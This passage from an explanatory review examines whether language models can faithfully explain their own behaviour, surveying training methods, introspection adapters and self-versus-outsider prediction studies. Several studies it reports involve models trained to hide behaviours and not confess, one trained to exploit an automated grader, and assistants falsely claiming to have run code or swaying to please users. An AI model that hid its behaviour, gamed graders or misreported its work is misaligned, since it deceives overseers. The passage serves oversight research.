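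Guo and colleagues tried it anyway, with an addition to the training that discourages the behaviour from changing. They minimised

L(M) = E[−log p_M(*e* | *q*)] + λ E[KL(p_M₀(*y* | *x*) ‖ p_M(*y* | *x*))]

Here M₀ is the original model and M is the model being trained. The first term is small when M assigns high probability to the explanation label *e* after a question *q*, such as "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" E is the average over the training examples, and all labels come from M₀.

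The second term compares the two models' ordinary answers *y* to inputs *x*. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far M's probabilities have moved from M₀'s. If M₀ refuses an application with probability 0.9 and M with probability 0.88, the divergence is about 0.002. If M's probability drops to 0.6, the divergence is about 0.23. λ sets the weight of this penalty, which is called a regulariser.

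The main experiments used Qwen 3 8B and three tasks. The model answered exam questions with and without a suggested answer, judged people's conduct in Reddit posts with and without an introductory instruction, and responded to harmless and harmful requests with and without a description of the user's role. A label had to indicate whether removing the cue (the suggested answer, instruction or role description) would change the response, and what the response would be without it.

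The regulariser reduced the change in behaviour but did not eliminate it. The explanations changed too, even though the labels stayed the same. On the exam questions, the explanations matched the trained model's current behaviour 88% of the time and the original model's behaviour 78.5% of the time. Where old and current behaviour implied different explanations, the explanation matched current behaviour 79% of the time on the exam questions, 82% on the Reddit posts and 63% on the requests. For example, the original model might answer A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B both times. The old label would then be that the hint changes the answer, but the trained model would correctly say that it does not.

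Guo and colleagues tested whether the new behaviour was easier to explain by training a fresh copy of the original model on the trained model's answers and explanations. The copy explained the trained model correctly only 78.5% of the time, so the new behaviour doesn't seem to have been easier to explain. The main result also held for four other models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

Without the regulariser, the effect disappeared, and the explanations matched the original model's behaviour better than the current model's. The model's behaviour also changed far more. By the end of training, its pairs of answers to the exam questions with and without the hint agreed with the original model's about 54% of the time, compared with 86% with the regulariser.

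### How accurate the labels have to be

Guo and colleagues suspected that explanations would track the model's current behaviour only if the training labels agreed with that behaviour often enough. They tested this by making new labels at every step and corrupting some of them. When at least 70% of the labels fitted the current behaviour, the explanations tracked it. At 60% or less, the explanations matched neither the current behaviour nor the original model's. In all these runs, the trained model agreed with the original only about half the time, so closeness to the original does not explain the difference.

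In another experiment, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on labels from a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, while the regulariser kept Qwen's behaviour close to its original behaviour. The explanations still matched the trained Qwen's behaviour better than Llama's or the original Qwen's, but their accuracy fell from 88% with Qwen's own labels to 69% with Llama's. Developers could therefore reuse labels from a similar model, contrary to what Cheah and colleagues suggest, but the explanations would be considerably less accurate.

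The two models' labels agreed on only 53% of examples, well below the 70% that the other experiment seemed to require. That experiment may have needed more agreement because its corrupted labels were random, whereas Llama's labels at least described some model's real behaviour. It also used a learning rate five times higher, so each training step changed the weights more. The researchers had chosen this rate because the corrupted labels did little damage at the lower one. The 70% threshold may therefore not hold in other set-ups.

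Other results also complicate this explanation. At very high learning rates, the model's behaviour moved far from the labels, yet its explanations favoured its current behaviour by an even wider margin. When the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, the effect did not appear, but the behaviour also changed less. They say they do not yet know all the conditions the effect depends on.

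### Whether answers and explanations share a source

Parcalabescu and Frank worried that a model might produce its answers and its explanations by separate processes. Guo and colleagues looked for a connection between the two with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They took pairs of exam questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to one question but not the other. They copied activations between the paired runs at many points in the network and measured how much each copy changed the model's answer and its explanation.

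Copies that strongly affected the answer also tended to affect the explanation. The correlation was 0.89 for the model trained with the regulariser, 0.53 for the one trained without it and 0.20 for the original model. Training with the regulariser therefore seems to have made the explanation depend on much the same activations as the answer.

This is better evidence of a connection than agreement between outputs, but it doesn't show that the model examines its decision and reports it. The answer and the explanation might both depend on how the network represents the question. The explanation also has to predict the answer *without* the hint. For that answer, the researchers found the correlation when they copied activations in one direction but not in the other, and they could not explain the difference.

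### Behaviour learned after the labels

A developer may want to train explanations at the same time as other abilities. To test whether explanations would stay accurate as a model learned new behaviour, Guo and colleagues invented nonsense science questions, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen", and taught the model arbitrary answers to them. They gave it explanation labels only for ordinary exam questions, but it still explained its behaviour correctly on 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had learned and 79.8% of new ones.

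To be counted right in the second figure, the model had to name the answer it would have given without the hint. The hints were random. Because the model nearly always followed them on the new questions, it could have guessed that removing a hint would usually change its answer, but that guess alone would not have been enough. The explanations still matched the model's behaviour when the researchers added more realistic training, including training on warm, empathetic replies of a kind known to make models more eager to agree with users.

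Another solution is to keep the model's behaviour almost unchanged. Karvonen and colleagues added a similar penalty when they trained Qwen 3 8B, and its ordinary behaviour changed about as much as when a model is compressed by storing its weights less precisely. The explanations became no more accurate, but a developer could use this method to teach a model to explain itself after all other training is finished, with little change to the product and no need to replace outdated labels.

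### Predicting edits and writing explanations

In hint tests, the cause is known in advance, which makes labels easy to produce but limits what the tests can teach. The investigations from CHIVE, the pipeline that searches for the causes of odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, are more varied. Karvonen and colleagues used them to train versions of two models. Some versions learned to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change a behaviour, and others learned to write a full report on why the behaviour occurred.

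Claude Opus had investigated the smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, which might therefore have improved by learning from a more capable model. The larger model, Qwen 3.5 397B, designed the experiments on itself, so it could not have improved this way.

Neither model saw hint tests during training. The table shows how often they correctly predicted whether removing a hint would change their answer, calculated from the error rates that Karvonen and colleagues report. The correct prediction was yes in half the cases, so guessing would score 50%. The last column is for Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations.

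| Model being explained | Hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | User's opinion on a moral dispute | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Suggested exam answer | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | User's opinion on a moral dispute | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | Suggested exam answer | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Both models improved on both tests, but for different reasons. Before training, the smaller model answered yes to almost every question, and it learned to answer no. The larger one had nearly always answered no, and still tended to after training. Both also improved on new CHIVE investigations, including some based on conversations from an automated tool that probes models for bad behaviour. The training transferred more broadly than Hase and Potts found, perhaps because the data covered thousands of different behaviours.

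Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. When asked why it had given its answer, the larger model became more accurate about whether the hint had affected it, improving from 59% to 68%. The smaller model did not improve. On the moral disputes, it learned to cite the user's opinion about equally often whether or not that opinion had changed its answer. Its explanations almost never mentioned the opinion before training, but afterwards they cited it as a reason in 84% of the cases where it had changed the answer and 82% of the cases where it hadn't.

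Karvonen and colleagues also gave the explanations to other models that had to predict the effects of edits. The trained explanations helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, which did better with the conversation alone. The explanations made confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and these were often wrong, so relying on them helped only the models that predicted poorly without them.

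The training reports may have encouraged this. For the coding mistake caused by the parameter names "max" and "min", the report gives the error rate after each of several edits, such as 57% when the names are "upper" and "lower". An investigator can give these rates because it has run the experiments. A model that learns to write such reports has to make similar claims about new behaviour without running any experiments, so it may learn to make up plausible results.

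The labels also differ in quality. A yes-or-no label records the measured effect of an edit, but a full report is an AI system's interpretation of several experiments. Karvonen and colleagues think many of these reports are partly wrong or leave out important causes, and they don't treat the reports as the truth.

### Planting the behaviour first

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided searching for causes by creating behaviours they could describe in advance. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to behave in a particular way, such as playing down fire risks or introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. They used the descriptions of these behaviours as labels to train one adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes whichever copy it is attached to describe its own behaviour.

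Unlike reruns, this method requires access to the weights. It also teaches models to report general habits rather than the reasons for a particular answer. But it addresses what Shenoy and colleagues call a "lack of ground-truth labels", and once the adapter is trained, applying it to new models built from the same original takes little compute.

The researchers tested the adapter on 56 models with hidden behaviours, which other researchers had trained not to confess. An AI investigator with access to the adapter included the right behaviour among its ten guesses 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next best tool. On another model, which researchers had trained to exploit flaws in an automated grader, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 planted habits but never the aim behind them, which was to get high scores from the grader.

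The method works less well for behaviour that the original model already had. In a test of two hidden behaviours, the adapter reported them 22% and 26% of the time when the researchers planted them after training the adapter, but only 8% and 10% of the time when they were present from the start. The adapter also produces many false alarms, often attributing behaviours from its training examples to models that don't have them, so an auditor would have to check each report by observing the model.

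### Training the behaviour to fit the explanation

*Self-CTRL* (2026) presents faithful self-explanation as consistency between what a model says about its behaviour and what it does, and makes that consistency a training goal. A model could reach this goal by changing either its explanation or its behaviour. If the bank's model says that it decides by income but actually uses postcodes, we can train it to mention postcodes or to stop using them.

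Li sees an advantage in training both the explanations and the behaviour. A model that has to behave as it says may come to rely on reasons that people can understand, and users could correct its behaviour by correcting its explanations. Someone who tells the bank's model to ignore postcodes wants its decisions to change as well as its explanations. But an applicant whom the model refused last month needs to know why it refused them then. If their letter wrongly said "because income is low", retraining the model to refuse people for low income would not make the letter true.

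Training for consistency alone could also make the decisions worse. The easiest model to explain might refuse everyone below a certain income and ignore everything else on the form. Hase and Potts saw a mild version of this when their training made some answers more predictable without making the reasoning more informative. Guo and colleagues checked for the problem and found that their model still gave a normal range of answers and was good at recognising both when a cue mattered and when it didn't. But a developer who measured only whether explanations matched behaviour could miss that the decisions had got worse.

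The labels also cover only the edits that someone tried. If nobody removes a postcode, the bank's model can learn to explain the influence of income perfectly and still never mention postcodes. Making more labels doesn't necessarily help, because many of them are easy to guess. Li's example is "Paris is the capital of", where anyone can tell that "Paris" matters more than "the" without knowing anything about the model. The useful examples are those where the model's behaviour is surprising, and these are harder to find.

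Even labels for every possible edit could not train a model to explain accurately how it uses the figures on the form. The subtraction model and the table model make the same decision on every application, so they would receive identical labels. Training could teach both to report which figures mattered, but it would reward a false account of how they used them as much as a true one.

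## Whether a model explains itself better than an outsider can

If we judge faithfulness by behaviour, a model's explanation of itself has no special authority just because it comes from the model. Suppose the bank hires an auditor who runs its model on hundreds of altered applications. She then writes to our applicant, "The model refused you because your income is low, and it would have approved the same form with an income of £45,000." When the applicant asks the model, it gives the same explanation. The two explanations are equally faithful, because the same reruns support both. If the model had cited the applicant's debts instead and the reruns had supported the auditor, her explanation would be the faithful one.

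Judging faithfulness by inner workings wouldn't give the model's own explanation special standing either, since a description of a circuit is equally true whether it comes from an engineer or the model. But the source of an explanation can still matter as evidence when nobody can run the test that would settle a question. It then helps to know whether models are usually more accurate about themselves than well-informed outsiders are. A model has what researchers call privileged access if it can explain or predict itself better than another model can from the same evidence about it. If models lack privileged access, the bank could have a separate model write its letters without losing accuracy.

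### Whether a model has any view of its own mechanism

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that a model's explanation of its output is just another output, and that the model has no access to the mechanism that produced the first one. On this account, the bank's model can explain the refusal no better than anyone else who has read it and the application.

A model's explanation of its refusal is a further output, as is a person's account of their own decision, but it can draw on information that an outsider lacks. The same weights produce the refusal and the explanation, and while the model writes the explanation it can still use activations from when it read the form. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives this as the reason to expect a model to oversee itself better than an outside monitor, which has only the text.

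A model doesn't necessarily use the information available to it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations contained the two paths by which it added 36 and 59, but it still said it had carried the 1. Sarkar's argument therefore can't settle the question without experiments.

### Training two models on the same behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, devised what has become the standard test:

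1. Collect model A's answers to a large number of prompts.
2. Train A to predict facts about those answers.
3. Train a different model, B, on the same examples.
4. Ask both to predict A's answers to new prompts.

If A does better, it has presumably used information that the examples don't contain. The researchers also swap the roles to check whether A did better only because it is the more capable model.

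The facts were small details of the model's own responses. For example, a model might answer "Togo" when asked which country comes next after Laos, Peru and Fiji. The training question would be what the second character of its response to that prompt would be, and the right reply is "o". Other questions were whether the model would give an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to reply immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

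After about 30,000 training examples, Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted its own answers to new kinds of prompt 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's answers 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o correctly predicted its own answers 49.4% of the time, and Llama correctly predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. More training did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's answers levelled off at around 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting its own answers.

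Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it further to predict itself. On prompts where its answer had changed, it predicted the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. The explanations that Guo and colleagues trained a model to give also tracked changes in behaviour.

The researchers suggest that the models simulate themselves. The network would work out "Togo" and take its second letter before it outputs anything. This would explain why models could not predict how long a response would be, what they would name the main character of a story, or whether a film review they wrote would be positive. These responses are probably too long to work out internally in one go.

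Without the training, most of the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer, so Sarkar's pessimism seems roughly right for models as developers release them. Two results from Song and colleagues also support it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they found that a model's stated judgements about whether sentences are grammatical matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models could not predict their own sampling temperature better than that of other models. Temperature is a setting for how randomly a program picks from the model's probabilities. This second failure is less surprising, because the program applies the setting after the network has finished its calculation, so the network could only infer it from the words already picked.

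Even the trained models had no advantage on the question closest to a self-explanation. The researchers trained Llama to predict whether it would change an answer if the user asked, "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, trained on the same examples, was right 76.5% of the time. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether a user's opinion would sway them.

### Training models to explain their internals

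In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied the same test to what happens inside a model. They used interpretability tools to make labels for three tasks, and found that models explained themselves better than outsiders did in all three.

In the first task, the explaining model had to describe features of a model's activations, such as one that responds to the names of cities. The researchers fed each feature into the explaining model as if it were a word. A language model judged how closely the descriptions matched reference ones, on a scale given here as 0 to 100. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 on its own features. On the same features, Qwen 3 8B scored 70 and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 64.

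But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with the same architecture, scored 77, as did a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training to follow instructions. When the features came from Gemma 2 9B, its instruction-trained version described them better than Gemma 2 9B itself did, by 57 to 43. The advantage seems to come from having similar activations, as closely related models do. An outsider can also gain much of it. Training a translation between the two models' activations first raised Llama 70B's score from 64 to 74.

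The second task was to predict how copying in activations from another prompt would change a model's output. When the output was Qwen's, Qwen predicted correctly 64% of the time and Llama 54%. When it was Llama's, Llama predicted correctly 49% of the time and Qwen 42%. A version of Qwen that never received the replacement activation still predicted Qwen's output correctly 60% of the time, so more than half of Qwen's lead over Llama did not depend on reading that activation.

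In the third task, the explaining model had to predict whether removing a hint from an exam question would change the answer given by itself or another model, and what the answer would then be. Qwen got both parts right 83.4% of the time for itself, while Llama did so 58.1% of the time for Qwen. Llama scored 63.8% on itself, and Qwen scored 56.7% on Llama. Li and colleagues therefore found an advantage for self-explanation on much the same kind of question where Binder and colleagues had found none.

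### Tests on more realistic behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues ran the test with the same pair of models, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the varied behaviours that CHIVE had collected. They trained each model on claims about how edits would change its own behaviour, and on the same kind of claims about the other model. For each model, the outsider did as well as the model itself. On new investigations, the self-trained models scored within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversations. Guessing scores 0.5 on this scale.

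A newer experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, researchers added a second role, the observer, to Qwen 3.6 27B and trained it to answer questions about what the model does in its usual role as an assistant. They tested it on questions such as whether the assistant had changed a moral judgement to please the user, or had claimed to have run code that it never ran. The observer averaged 0.907 on the same scale, while two larger outside models trained on the same data averaged 0.684 and 0.647.

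That comparison probably exaggerates the observer's advantage. Another outside model, which had no such training and only read the transcripts, scored 0.828. This was well above the two trained outsiders, which may have been poor choices for the task or have learned badly from the data. The observer led the best outsider by about 0.08, and the lead disappeared when both could reason before answering (0.823 against 0.822). The paper leaves open whether the observer introspects or has just learned a good model of the assistant.

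### Borrowing another model's explanation

Most of these tests use predictions. Mayne and colleagues tested ordinary-language explanations from models with no special training. They replaced a model's explanation of its answer with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They then used the normalised gain to compare how much each explanation helped observers predict the first model's behaviour.

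In all five families, a model's own explanations helped observers predict it more than an outside model's explanations did. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 models, with gains of 35.9% from their own explanations and 31.7% from outside ones, and smallest for Gemma 3, at 35.0% and 33.2%. Models' own explanations helped more even when the outside model was stronger. But outside explanations still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what observers learned was not specific to the model they were predicting.

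Some of the remaining advantage may come from private reasoning. A model that reasons before it answers can consult that reasoning when it explains itself, which the outsider cannot do. Mayne and colleagues point out that the Gemma 3 models do not reason before answering and still had an advantage, which they take as evidence of introspection. However, they randomly varied whether models explained themselves before or after answering, so some of Gemma's explanations may have helped produce the answers they explained.

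The outsiders were also at a disadvantage, because each had explained its own answer and had no information about the other model. If a bank's model and a rival's model refuse the same applicant, the rival model's explanation describes the reasons for its own refusal, so we would expect it to fit the bank's model less well. An auditor who had studied the bank's model might explain its refusal better than either model.

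*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives some evidence that models have no advantage over outsiders in predicting how they will behave in a range of tests. When a model read a record of its own past behaviour, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with what it did. Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same record, reached 0.28. Sonnet 4 may just be better at interpreting such records, but models also predicted no better from their own records than from another model's.

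### Reporting learned preferences

Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested models' reports of how they weigh different considerations. They trained models to make choices according to randomly chosen weights, then asked the models to state those weights. In the bank's case, this would be like training the model on thousands of decisions in which debts count three times as much as income, without telling it so, and then asking it how much each counts.

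The models reported their weights with some success. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) explains why they could not have done this by common sense alone. The weights were random, and when the researchers asked models without the training to guess them, the guesses had almost no correlation with the true weights (0.10 and −0.01). The trained models also made their choices and reported their weights in separate sessions, so they could not infer the weights from their earlier choices.

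But the training might have stored a fact such as "I care most about debts" alongside the habit. The model could then recall the fact without examining any decision. *Can LLMs Introspect?* notes that Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and that their method tests lasting traits rather than the computation behind a single answer, which is what our applicant asked about.

The experiment also doesn't compare the trained models with an outsider who has the same evidence. The untrained models had never seen the training choices, but a statistician who had seen them could estimate the weights. The result shows that models can describe something they learned only from examples, but not that they can describe themselves more accurately than someone who has studied the same examples.

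### Why the results conflict

The table compares the designs. Except in the row for Mayne and colleagues, the outsider trained on the same data as the model.

| Study | What the explainer had to get right | Model itself | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A detail of Llama 70B's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether "Are you sure?" would change Llama 70B's answer | 74.5% | 76.5% |
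| Li and colleagues | Qwen 3 8B's answer without a hint, and whether it would differ | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Li and colleagues | The same for Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 56.7% |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit would change a behaviour | No advantage | No advantage |
| *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* | Whether the assistant had misbehaved | 0.907 | 0.684 |
| Mayne and colleagues | Reasons that help observers predict GPT-5 models | 35.9% | 31.7% |

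Much of the conflict may come from mixing two kinds of self-knowledge, a model's ability to predict its own answers and its ability to predict what would sway them. Binder and colleagues found a clear advantage in the first, but their null results, and those of Karvonen and colleagues, concern the second.

The hint test used by Li and colleagues involves both kinds. Each hint named one of four options at random, so about a quarter of the hints would have matched the answer the model was going to give anyway. Even a model that followed every hint would therefore change its answer only about 75% of the time. Qwen changed its answer in 67% of cases, so it followed roughly nine in ten of the hints that differed from its own answer. This suggests that, to predict whether a hint had changed its answer, Qwen needed to know little more than what it would have answered without the hint.

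Llama received a weaker hint, which gave the answer to a "previous, unrelated question". It changed its answer in only 37% of cases, so it followed about half of the hints it disagreed with. To predict its own behaviour, it had to know both its original answer and whether the hint would sway it. When asked only whether Llama's answer would change, Llama scored 74 and Qwen scored 71, a difference that could be chance with about 1,400 test questions. When asked the same about Qwen's answers, Qwen scored 87 and Llama scored 71. A model's advantage in predicting itself was much smaller when it had to know what influenced its answers than when it mainly had to know the answers themselves.

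The position of the hint may also have helped. Because these models process text from left to right and the hint came after the question, the activations for the question were the same as they would have been without the hint. Those activations may already have contained much of the original answer. An edit in a CHIVE investigation can come anywhere in a long prompt, and the behaviour may appear only after several paragraphs of the response. If models predict themselves by simulating a short answer, as Binder and colleagues suggest, they would have much less information to use in such an investigation.

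Karvonen and colleagues also filtered their test cases in a way that may have favoured outsiders. Because they wanted behaviour with a coherent cause, they removed behaviour that changes for no apparent reason, such as a story's protagonist becoming Anna instead of Sarah after a slight rewording. But an intelligent outsider can often guess a coherent cause, and Binder and colleagues found models' clearest advantage over outsiders in arbitrary preferences between words. The filters may not explain the result, though, since Karvonen and colleagues say that removing them did not change their overall conclusions.

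Researchers could test this account directly by selecting questions on which two models give the same answer without a hint but respond differently to the hint. Neither model would then gain an advantage from knowing its own answer without the hint, so any remaining advantage in explaining itself would have to come from knowing how the hint influenced it.

### What counts as introspection

Researchers also disagree about what such an advantage would prove. Binder and colleagues count a fact as introspective if a model reports it correctly and a stronger model with the same training data doesn't. This definition rules out some sources of the model's knowledge but doesn't specify how the model obtained it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models are, because each has access to the abstractions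 it has learned. But it denies that these results demonstrate explicit awareness of how the model is processing a prompt. Llama's close relatives had similar abstractions but no access to Llama itself, and they could describe its features as well as Llama could. This suggests the same interpretation.

In *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li, the first author of the study with the three tasks, defines introspection more broadly, to cover consistency with both a model's behaviour and its mechanism. This combines the two standards in dispute, but they still give different answers about the table model's claim that it subtracted the applicant's debts.

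Consistency also doesn't depend on who gives the explanation. The auditor's letter could fit the bank's model in both respects without her having introspected. We can therefore use a definition based on consistency to judge whether an explanation is good, but we have to compare the model with outsiders to find out whether the model had any special means of producing it.

There is little evidence of such means for the reasons behind a decision. *Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine, Chughtai and colleagues, 2024), cited in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could predict which of two rules they would use when both applied equally well to a case. All the models did only slightly better than chance. Those models are old and weren't trained for the task, but the question is similar to our applicant's when either a low income or large debts would have been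 enough for a refusal.
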